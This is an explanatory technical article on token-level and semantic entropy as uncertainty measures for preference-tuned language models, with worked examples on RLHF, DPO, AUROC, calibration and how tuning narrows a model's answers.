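# Token-level entropy and semantic entropy as uncertainty measures in preference-tuned language models

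## What is uncertainty estimation, and what kind of model is a preference-tuned one?

Uncertainty estimation means giving each of a language model's answers a number that rises with the chance that the answer is wrong. The number has to come from the model itself because the right answer isn't available when the model is used. The wording of an answer reveals little about whether it is correct, since language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. A hospital that lets a model answer questions about drug doses could, for instance, send answers with high uncertainty scores to a pharmacist and let the rest through.

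*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sorts existing uncertainty estimation methods into two families. Confidence-based methods mostly use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They include token-level entropy, which is roughly how widely the model spread its probability across the options for each word. Consistency-based methods sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, one of these methods, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning.

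Most users of language models use a preference-tuned one, which its developer has trained further on judgements of which answer is better. This tuning causes problems for token-level entropy and semantic entropy because it changes the probabilities from which both are calculated.

### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole answer is a product of such terms:

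$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters.

To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same answer, apart from numerical noise. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can diverge wherever several tokens have substantial probability. Temperature, $\tau$, changes the distribution by raising every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it towards greedy decoding, and higher values flatten it.

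Shannon entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and assigns probability 0.5 to Canberra, 0.25 to Sydney and 0.125 each to Melbourne and Perth, treating each name as one token. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats with natural logarithms. Four equally likely names would give 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and complete certainty about one name would give zero. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises Canberra's probability to 0.73 and reduces the entropy to 1.19 bits. Agreement among sampled answers may therefore result from a narrow model distribution or from a low sampling temperature.

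Entropy doesn't depend on which city is actually the capital. If we swapped the probabilities for Canberra and Sydney, the entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but the model's most probable answer would be wrong. Entropy can therefore help detect errors only to the extent that a model spreads its probability more widely on the questions it gets wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) finds that the extent to which models do this varies a great deal between them, and uses the label "confidently wrong" for false answers with low entropy.

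### The training stages

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a tuned model of the same size, replies in two sentences.

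Next, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pre-training loss to example answers to instructions. The loss usually skips the prompt tokens, so the model learns to write only the replies. At this stage the model is still trained to imitate one given answer, token by token.

Preference tuning works on whole answers and comparisons between them. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. After SFT on about 13,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 further prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a single score, higher for answers that people preferred. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a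 probability, so if one answer leads by one point, a labeller is predicted to prefer it about 73% of the time. The language model then wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it to earn higher rewards.

The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained on its score alone will find text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting KL-regularised objective as

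$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, viewed as a distribution over whole answers. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $r_\phi(x,y)$ the reward model's number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and over answers that the model itself samples. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart, and is zero when they are identical:

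$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, relative to the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so in practice the penalty is calculated from the tokens the model samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty at each token as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for it. If the tuned model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the penalty is $\beta \ln 4$, about $1.39\beta$. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer.

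*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as discouraging the tuned model from making answers likely that were unlikely under the reference model. The penalty can be much smaller for dropping some of the reference model's answers than for adding new ones. Suppose the SFT model, which serves as the reference, gives two answers a probability of about 0.5 each. A tuned model that only ever gives the first has a divergence of about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A tuned model that only ever gives some other answer, to which the SFT model assigned a probability of one in a million, has a divergence of 13.8.

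Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless say the KL term is included partly because it keeps answers diverse and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. How much diversity it protects must depend on how large $\beta$ is relative to the rewards.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It takes pairs of answers, a preferred $y_w$ and a rejected $y_l$, and minimises

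$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes a variant of DPO with an extra term that works against this.

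Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. In the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, RLVR comes last, after SFT on about a million examples and preference tuning on about a million pairs, and uses only about 10,000 prompts. Other recipes order the stages differently. DeepSeek R1's training began with fine-tuning on more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning, followed by a large RLVR stage, another round of SFT, and a final stage that mixed verifiable rewards with preference rewards. Several 2026 models were made by training a set of specialists separately and then distilling them into one model.

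Researchers cannot tell which training stage caused a change in uncertainty by comparing a finished assistant with its base model, because the two differ by every stage after pretraining. To isolate the cause, they need the checkpoints saved between stages, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish.

### Ranking, calibration and selective prediction

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate ways. Wrong answers can receive higher scores than right ones, or the scores can match the actual error rate. In the following example, five invented answers each have a score meant as the probability that the answer is wrong.

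| Answer | Score | Score halved | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | wrong |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | right |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | wrong |
| D | 0.2 | 0.10 | right |
| E | 0.1 | 0.05 | right |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The two wrong answers (A and C) and three right ones (B, D and E) make six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except C and B, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

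Halving every score keeps the order the same, so the same five pairs win and the AUROC is still 0.83, but it does not preserve calibration. The original scores average 0.4, which matches the two errors in five answers, while the halved scores average 0.2, which would match only one error in five. Five answers are too few to establish calibration, which is about long-run frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the requirement that answers given with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. If answers like A had been wrong 80% of the time, they would still be wrong 80% of the time after their score was halved to 0.4.

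In real measurements, too, a score can do better on one of these two qualities and worse on the other. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one set of results in which mean token entropy has an AUROC of 69.4 (on a scale of 100) and perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, is slightly ahead at 71.0. Perplexity did much worse on expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with 73.9 against 56.7. I would not rely on the exact sizes of the calibration errors, because entropy has to be converted into a probability before the error is meaningful.

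The formula in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only strict wins, so it would give five identical scores an AUROC of zero. The standard practice is to give each tied pair half a point. The six tied pairs then earn three points out of six, for an AUROC of 0.5, which means the score is of no use for telling the answers apart.

Most users ultimately want selective prediction, in which the system answers when the uncertainty score is low and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. In the five-answer example above, full coverage gives 60% accuracy, and answering only the two lowest-scoring questions gives 100%. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested selective prediction using the token-level entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy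 rose from 84.4% on all 500 problems to 93.2% on the less uncertain half. About 17 of the 250 accepted answers were still wrong, compared with an expected 39 in a random half.

Even when scores rank answers well, a user still has to choose a cut-off. With a fixed cut-off of 0.3, the original scores let through D and E, which are both right, but the halved scores also let through B and C, and C is wrong. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the answers with the lowest scores are right. If ninety of a hundred wrong answers score above every right answer and the other ten score below every right answer, the AUROC is 0.9, but a cautious user who accepts only the ten lowest-scoring answers gets ten wrong ones. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* argues for judging scores at the error rate that a deployment can tolerate.

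A tuned model that gives the same wrong answer every time would produce errors of this kind. Its samples agree, so its semantic entropy is zero, the same score as for a question it reliably gets right. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.500 for sampling-based scores on questions where all the samples fall into one group. When every score is zero, AUROC must be 0.500 because of how it treats ties. Measurements are needed to show how often tuned models get into that state, whether token probabilities can still help detect errors when they do, and which scores still separate right answers from wrong ones after tuning.

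## How are token-level entropy and semantic entropy computed, and how are they related?

Token-level entropy and semantic entropy are both Shannon entropies. Token-level entropy is computed over the tokens that could come next at a given point in an answer, and semantic entropy over the meanings that the whole answer could have. A model can spread its probability over many tokens while putting nearly all of it on one meaning, so a question can have high token-level entropy and semantic entropy close to zero.

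### Token-level entropy

The entropy at position $t$ of an answer is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} P_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t})\,\log P_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The highest possible value is $\log|\mathcal{V}|$. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give 131,072 tokens as the vocabulary size of the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which makes its maximum 11.8 nats. Averages over real answers are far lower. Liu measured 0.19 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

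An answer of $n$ tokens has $n$ such entropies, and an uncertainty score has to combine them into one number. The usual choice is the mean:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t$$

Mean entropy can hide a single uncertain word. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date with an entropy of 1.62 nats, while the other 19 tokens have 0.02 nats each. The mean is 0.10 nats, the same as for a sentence with 0.10 nats at every token. The maximum distinguishes the two sentences (1.62 against 0.10), and *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) defines both a mean and a maximum for each sentence. But the maximum can come from a harmless choice, such as between "The" and "It" at the start of a sentence, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) describes a weighted mean, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer.

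Liu also tried the standard deviation of the entropies within an answer. On the 500 GSM8K problems, the AUROC was 0.706 for the mean, 0.715 for the standard deviation and 0.724 for the maximum. The 95% confidence intervals are each about 0.14 wide, so these results don't establish that any of the three is better.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and maximum of an answer's token entropies into one score. They collect token entropies from answers known to be right, then calculate the share of those entropies at or below the new answer's mean and the share at or below its maximum. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares, so shares of 80% and 98% give √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89. To test whether the mean leaves out useful information, they removed the difference in mean entropy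 between right and wrong answers, and the shape of the distribution still helped tell them apart.

Users of a commercial model often can't compute $H_t$ exactly. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek at the time gave users log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Moslonka and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the visible tokens alone, while *HALT* (2026) first rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Both estimates are too low whenever the hidden tokens have any probability, and with 20 visible tokens neither can exceed log 20, or about 3.0 nats.

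If one token at a position has probability 0.7 and ten others have 0.03 each, the true entropy is 1.30 nats. If only the top five tokens are visible, 18% of the probability is missing. Applying the formula to those five gives 0.67 nats, or 0.62 if their probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1. *Tokenization counts* (2024) derives a better estimate from the fact that no unseen token can be more probable than the fifth. Each unseen token therefore has a negative log-probability of at least $-\log p_5$, so adding the missing probability times $-\log p_5$ to the unrescaled sum still gives a lower bound on the true entropy. In this example the bound equals the true entropy, 1.30 nats, because the unseen tokens are just as probable as the fifth.

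The missing probability is usually small. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the ten most probable tokens left out less than 0.01% of the probability at the median position. Even if that remainder were spread evenly over another 40 tokens, it would add only about 0.002 bits to the entropy. *HALT* reports that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. A missing 5% could add up to 0.74 nats if it were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The loss tends to be largest where the distribution is flattest, so I expect truncation to affect the maximum more than the mean.

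### Entropy and the probability of the chosen token

Token-level entropy is the average of the negative log-probability $-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over every token the model could produce at step $t$, weighted by probability. It is easy to confuse with the negative log-probability of the token the model picked, but entropy depends only on the text so far, not on which token comes next. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token has the lowest negative log-probability of all the candidates, so its value never exceeds the entropy.

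The two scores can also put answers in opposite order:

| Next-token probabilities | Negative log-probability of the top token (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 and ten tokens at 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.30 |

The 0.6/0.4 split looks more uncertain by negative log-probability, because its top token is less probable, but the distribution with ten small alternatives looks almost twice as uncertain by entropy. Such reversals need at least three options, because with only two, a higher top probability always means a lower entropy.

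Liu calls the scores based on token probabilities "rank-equivalent" when all the samples share one meaning, and concludes that they must then have the same AUROC. The table shows that this is false in general, even when the samples agree, since the options in either row could all be ways of starting the same answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* also reports different AUROCs for mean token entropy and perplexity, whereas two scores that ranked answers identically would have equal AUROCs.

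### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. A model that gives equal probability to "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about the phrasing. Their solution is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before taking the entropy:

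$$p(c\mid x) = \sum_{y\in c} P_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a semantic cluster, a set of answers with the same meaning. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers into one cluster gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

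In practice, semantic entropy is estimated from a sample of answers, because no program can list every possible one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at temperature 1, with cut-offs that exclude improbable tokens. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1 and use the semantic entropy of the ten to predict whether it is right. Semantic entropy is therefore a score for the question, unlike token-level entropy, which is a score for one particular answer.

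The sampling temperature matters more for semantic entropy than for token-level entropy. Moslonka and colleagues note that model-serving software typically returns log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose. A lower temperature therefore changes which tokens the model samples, but not the token-level entropy reported after a given piece of text. It also makes samples agree more often, which lowers semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of answers against their accuracy.

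The next step is to decide which answers mean the same. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. They test this with DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris".

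Requiring entailment in both directions separates answers that differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the samples formed two clusters. The method flagged the answer as unreliable even though the samples were compatible.

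To form the clusters, the program goes through the samples in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing cluster. If the entailment test succeeds in both directions, the sample joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. Ten samples require 45 comparisons, or 90 entailment judgements, if their meanings all differ, but only nine comparisons if they all share one meaning.

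This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgements can violate this assumption. Suppose it judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A equivalent to C. If A comes first, the clusters are {A, B} and {C}, and the entropy is 0.64 nats when each sample counts equally. If B comes first, all three samples join one cluster and the entropy is zero. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can matter but found no noticeable problem in practice. On 300 pairs they labelled by hand, the classifier was right about 93% of the time for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% for CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, its accuracy fell to 61%.

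The last step is to give each cluster a probability and take the entropy. The simplest way is to count. If ten samples split into clusters of six, three and one, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers fall into one cluster, its share is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Farquhar and colleagues call this count-based variant discrete semantic entropy. It requires only the text of the answers, so they could use it on GPT-4 even though OpenAI didn't then reveal that model's output probabilities.

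The probability-weighted variant uses the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers. Suppose the distinct wordings in the same three clusters have total probabilities of 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06. The other 0.40 belongs to answers that were not sampled. Dividing by the sum of 0.60 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.80 nats rather than 0.90. Each distinct wording should be added only once, because adding it again for every repeat would count its frequency twice.

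Farquhar and colleagues normalise these probabilities by length so that long answers don't look improbable merely because they are long. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.12. Length normalisation replaces this product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9. Two such answers in one cluster would add up to 1.8, so the cluster values must be rescaled to sum to one. They say length normalisation has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification, and they found that the count-based variant performed about as well.

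The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print for their estimate instead takes the unweighted average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters found. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, although the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. They call the estimate unbiased, but that would require each cluster to be counted as often as the model produces it, and their algorithm lists each cluster once. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use the probability-weighted sum, which gives the correct value in this example. Semantic entropies from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

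Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model gives a second meaning 5% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.20 nats, but ten samples will all miss that meaning with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the model has only one answer. Ten samples can form only 42 different combinations of cluster sizes, so many questions get identical scores when cluster probabilities are estimated from counts.

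Clusters also ignore how close two meanings are. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being as different as "apple" and "house". The paper proposes an alternative that uses degrees of similarity.

### How the two measures are related

Sequence entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers, connects the two measures. Let $Y$ be the answer and $C$ its meaning. Each answer belongs to exactly one cluster, so its probability is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its wording given that meaning:

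$$P(y\mid x) = p(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid c,x)$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Averaging the negative logarithms over all answers gives

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{sequence entropy}} = \underbrace{H(C\mid x)}_{\text{semantic entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,H(Y\mid C=c,x)}_{\text{average entropy of wording within a meaning}}$$

Suppose a model's answers to a question can have two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each meaning has four equally likely wordings. The semantic entropy is 0.325 nats. Within each meaning, the entropy of the wording is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The sequence entropy is therefore 0.325 + 1.386 = 1.711 nats. Calculating it directly from the eight answers, four with probability 0.225 and four with 0.025, gives the same total.

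Over 80% of the sequence entropy in this example comes from differences in wording, not meaning. If training reduced the model to one wording per meaning, sequence entropy would fall from 1.711 to 0.325 and semantic entropy wouldn't change. If training removed the less likely meaning and kept the four wordings of the other, sequence entropy would fall only to 1.386, but semantic entropy would fall to zero. We can't tell which of these happened from a change in sequence entropy alone.

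Token-level entropy comes in because a model builds its answers one token at a time. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that if you add up the token entropies along each answer, including the decision to stop, and average the totals over answers sampled from the model, you get the sequence entropy:

$$H(Y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right]$$

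$N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, including the end marker. The expected total of the token entropies therefore equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of wording.

The score usually called token-level entropy doesn't satisfy this equation because it averages token entropies over one greedy answer. For example, a model might start its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it always stops. After "No" it gives one of four equally likely reasons, then stops. The first token has an entropy of 0.673 nats and the choice of reason has 1.386, so the sequence entropy is 0.673 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 1.228 nats. The greedy answer is "Yes", with token entropies of 0.673 and, for the end marker, zero. Their sum is 0.673 and their mean is 0.337. The sum leaves out the choice of reason, which occurs only after "No", and the mean is half the sum because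 the end marker counts as a second token.

Sampling many answers would avoid following only one path, but the equation would still not hold if we averaged over length. Suppose two answers are equally likely, one with 2 tokens and a total of 2 nats, the other with 10 tokens and a total of 1 nat. They average 1 and 0.1 nats per token, and the mean of those averages is 0.55. Dividing the average total of 1.5 nats by the average length of 6 tokens instead gives 0.25. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two methods because the first weights every answer equally, while the second weights every token equally.

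So no formula converts mean token entropy into semantic entropy. But if every sample agrees because the semantic entropy really is zero, the equations show that all the sequence entropy comes from differences in wording. For a mathematics problem with answers clustered by their final number, "wording" includes the choice of reasoning steps, which might well be related to errors. For a short factual answer, it might only be the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Whether this entropy helps detect errors has to be tested on each kind of task.

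### The original results and the costs

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer.

With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.802 for length-normalised entropy. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. The model's samples varied more when it was wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed an average of 3.89 clusters for questions it answered wrongly and 1.89 for questions it answered correctly. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. The number of clusters alone, used as the uncertainty measure, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

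Semantic entropy had a fairly small advantage over length-normalised entropy, which differs from token-level entropy in the sense used here. Length-normalised entropy averages the negative log-probabilities of the chosen tokens over several sampled answers, so it needs as much sampling as semantic entropy does. The "naive entropy" baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' later tests on chat models also uses several samples. Neither comparison tests semantic entropy against the mean token entropy of one greedy answer.

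Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method targets "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. The OPT results show that base models often give varying answers when they are wrong, but don't show that this is still true after preference tuning.

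Token-level entropy takes almost no extra computation once a model has written an answer, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. Semantic entropy needs around ten further answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that it takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary generation, and they train small classifiers on the model's internal states to avoid the extra samples. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten.

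Clustering requires less computation if a small model does it. According to Kuhn and colleagues, DeBERTa compares a pair of answers faster than the main model generates one token. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the entailment judgements because it agreed well with human raters, but each judgement requires a call to a much larger model. Long answers require still more computation because their parts can agree or disagree separately. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

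Access to log-probabilities can matter more than the amount of compute each measure needs. If a provider hides log-probabilities, users can't calculate token-level entropy, but they can still calculate count-based semantic entropy by asking the model the same question ten times.

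## What does tuning do to the variety of a model's tokens, wordings and meanings?

Tuned models give less varied answers than their base models in almost every published comparison. The effect on the two uncertainty measures depends on whether a model loses alternative wordings or alternative meanings, since only the loss of meanings lowers semantic entropy. Most tuned models have lost some variety of meaning, while changes in vocabulary are mixed. In a few models, token-level entropy rose even though the answers became more alike.

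### Tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing of token choices with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The name comes from viewing generation as a tree that forks at each token. A balanced tree with $B$ branches at each fork and $N$ levels has $B^N$ endpoints, and the sequence entropy is the logarithm of that number, $N \log B$.

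To estimate it, they sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1. They averaged the token entropies within each answer, averaged those values over the 50 answers and took the exponential. For long answers, computing the full entropy at every token needed too much memory, so they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens instead. The two quantities can differ a lot at any single token, but the differences average out over a long sampled answer.

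In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in entropy from 2.48 nats to 0.18.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on. This happens in both base and tuned models, so tuning doesn't cause the decline, although it lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper. The branching factor falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped at that point and then fell again as the model continued.

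The size of the drop from base to tuned models depends on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and calculated entropy over those. A position where one token has a probability of 0.92 and eight others have 0.01 each has a true entropy of 0.45 nats, but this method gives it zero. Tuned models probably reach such positions more often, so the cut-off may exaggerate the ratio. At a temperature of 0.6 on science and mathematics exam questions, the branching factor was nearly the same for the base version of Llama-3-70B (1.31) and the tuned version (1.28).

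The direction of the change is more certain. Cheng and colleagues calculated entropy over the 100 most probable tokens instead of using the 90% cut-off. They compared base and tuned versions of three models on four tasks, and the tuned version had a lower branching factor in all 12 comparisons. The drop ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B on mathematics to 82% for Gemma-3-12B on sentence completion.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found a similar fall in mean token entropy, from 1.48 in a base model to 0.96 in its aligned version, and concluded that the aligned model could not produce semantically diverse text. That conclusion doesn't follow, because only zero token entropy would rule out variety of meaning. For example, a model might start with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5, and then write 99 tokens that the first one fully determines. Its mean token entropy would be only 0.007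 nats, but its semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats, the maximum for two meanings.

### Answers

The most direct test of variety at the level of answers is to tell a model how varied it should be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models a target distribution, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and asked for one draw per call. After 200 calls, they compared the frequencies $q$ with the target $p$ using the total-variation distance:

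$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 when the frequencies match the target and 1 when the two distributions have no option in common. GPT-4o always answered A, so it missed the 70/30 target by ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 on average by chance, given five equally likely options and 200 calls.

Jang and colleagues then tested three base models and their tuned versions on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, five equally likely options and two uneven five-way distributions. The average distance from the target rose after tuning in all three model families.

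| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the most probable option would average exactly 0.54 on these targets. The tuned Qwen model's scores match what such a model would get on each of the five targets, so it had in effect stopped sampling.

A model can miss the target by being too varied as well as too narrow, so distance to target doesn't measure narrowness alone. A model that answered A and B equally often would miss the 70/30 target by 0.2. The tuned Llama model came closer to that target than its base version did (0.02 against 0.15), even though it did worse on average.

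The collapse can occur even when the model can describe the target accurately. GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it drew samples, but only 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities in a single reply.

A request for a random draw is unusual because repeating one answer is always a mistake. On a factual question, repetition may mean that the model knows the answer. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied multiple-choice questions with known answers. They rescaled the probabilities a model gave the options to sum to one, calculated the entropy and divided it by the logarithm of the number of options, so that 1 means complete uncertainty.

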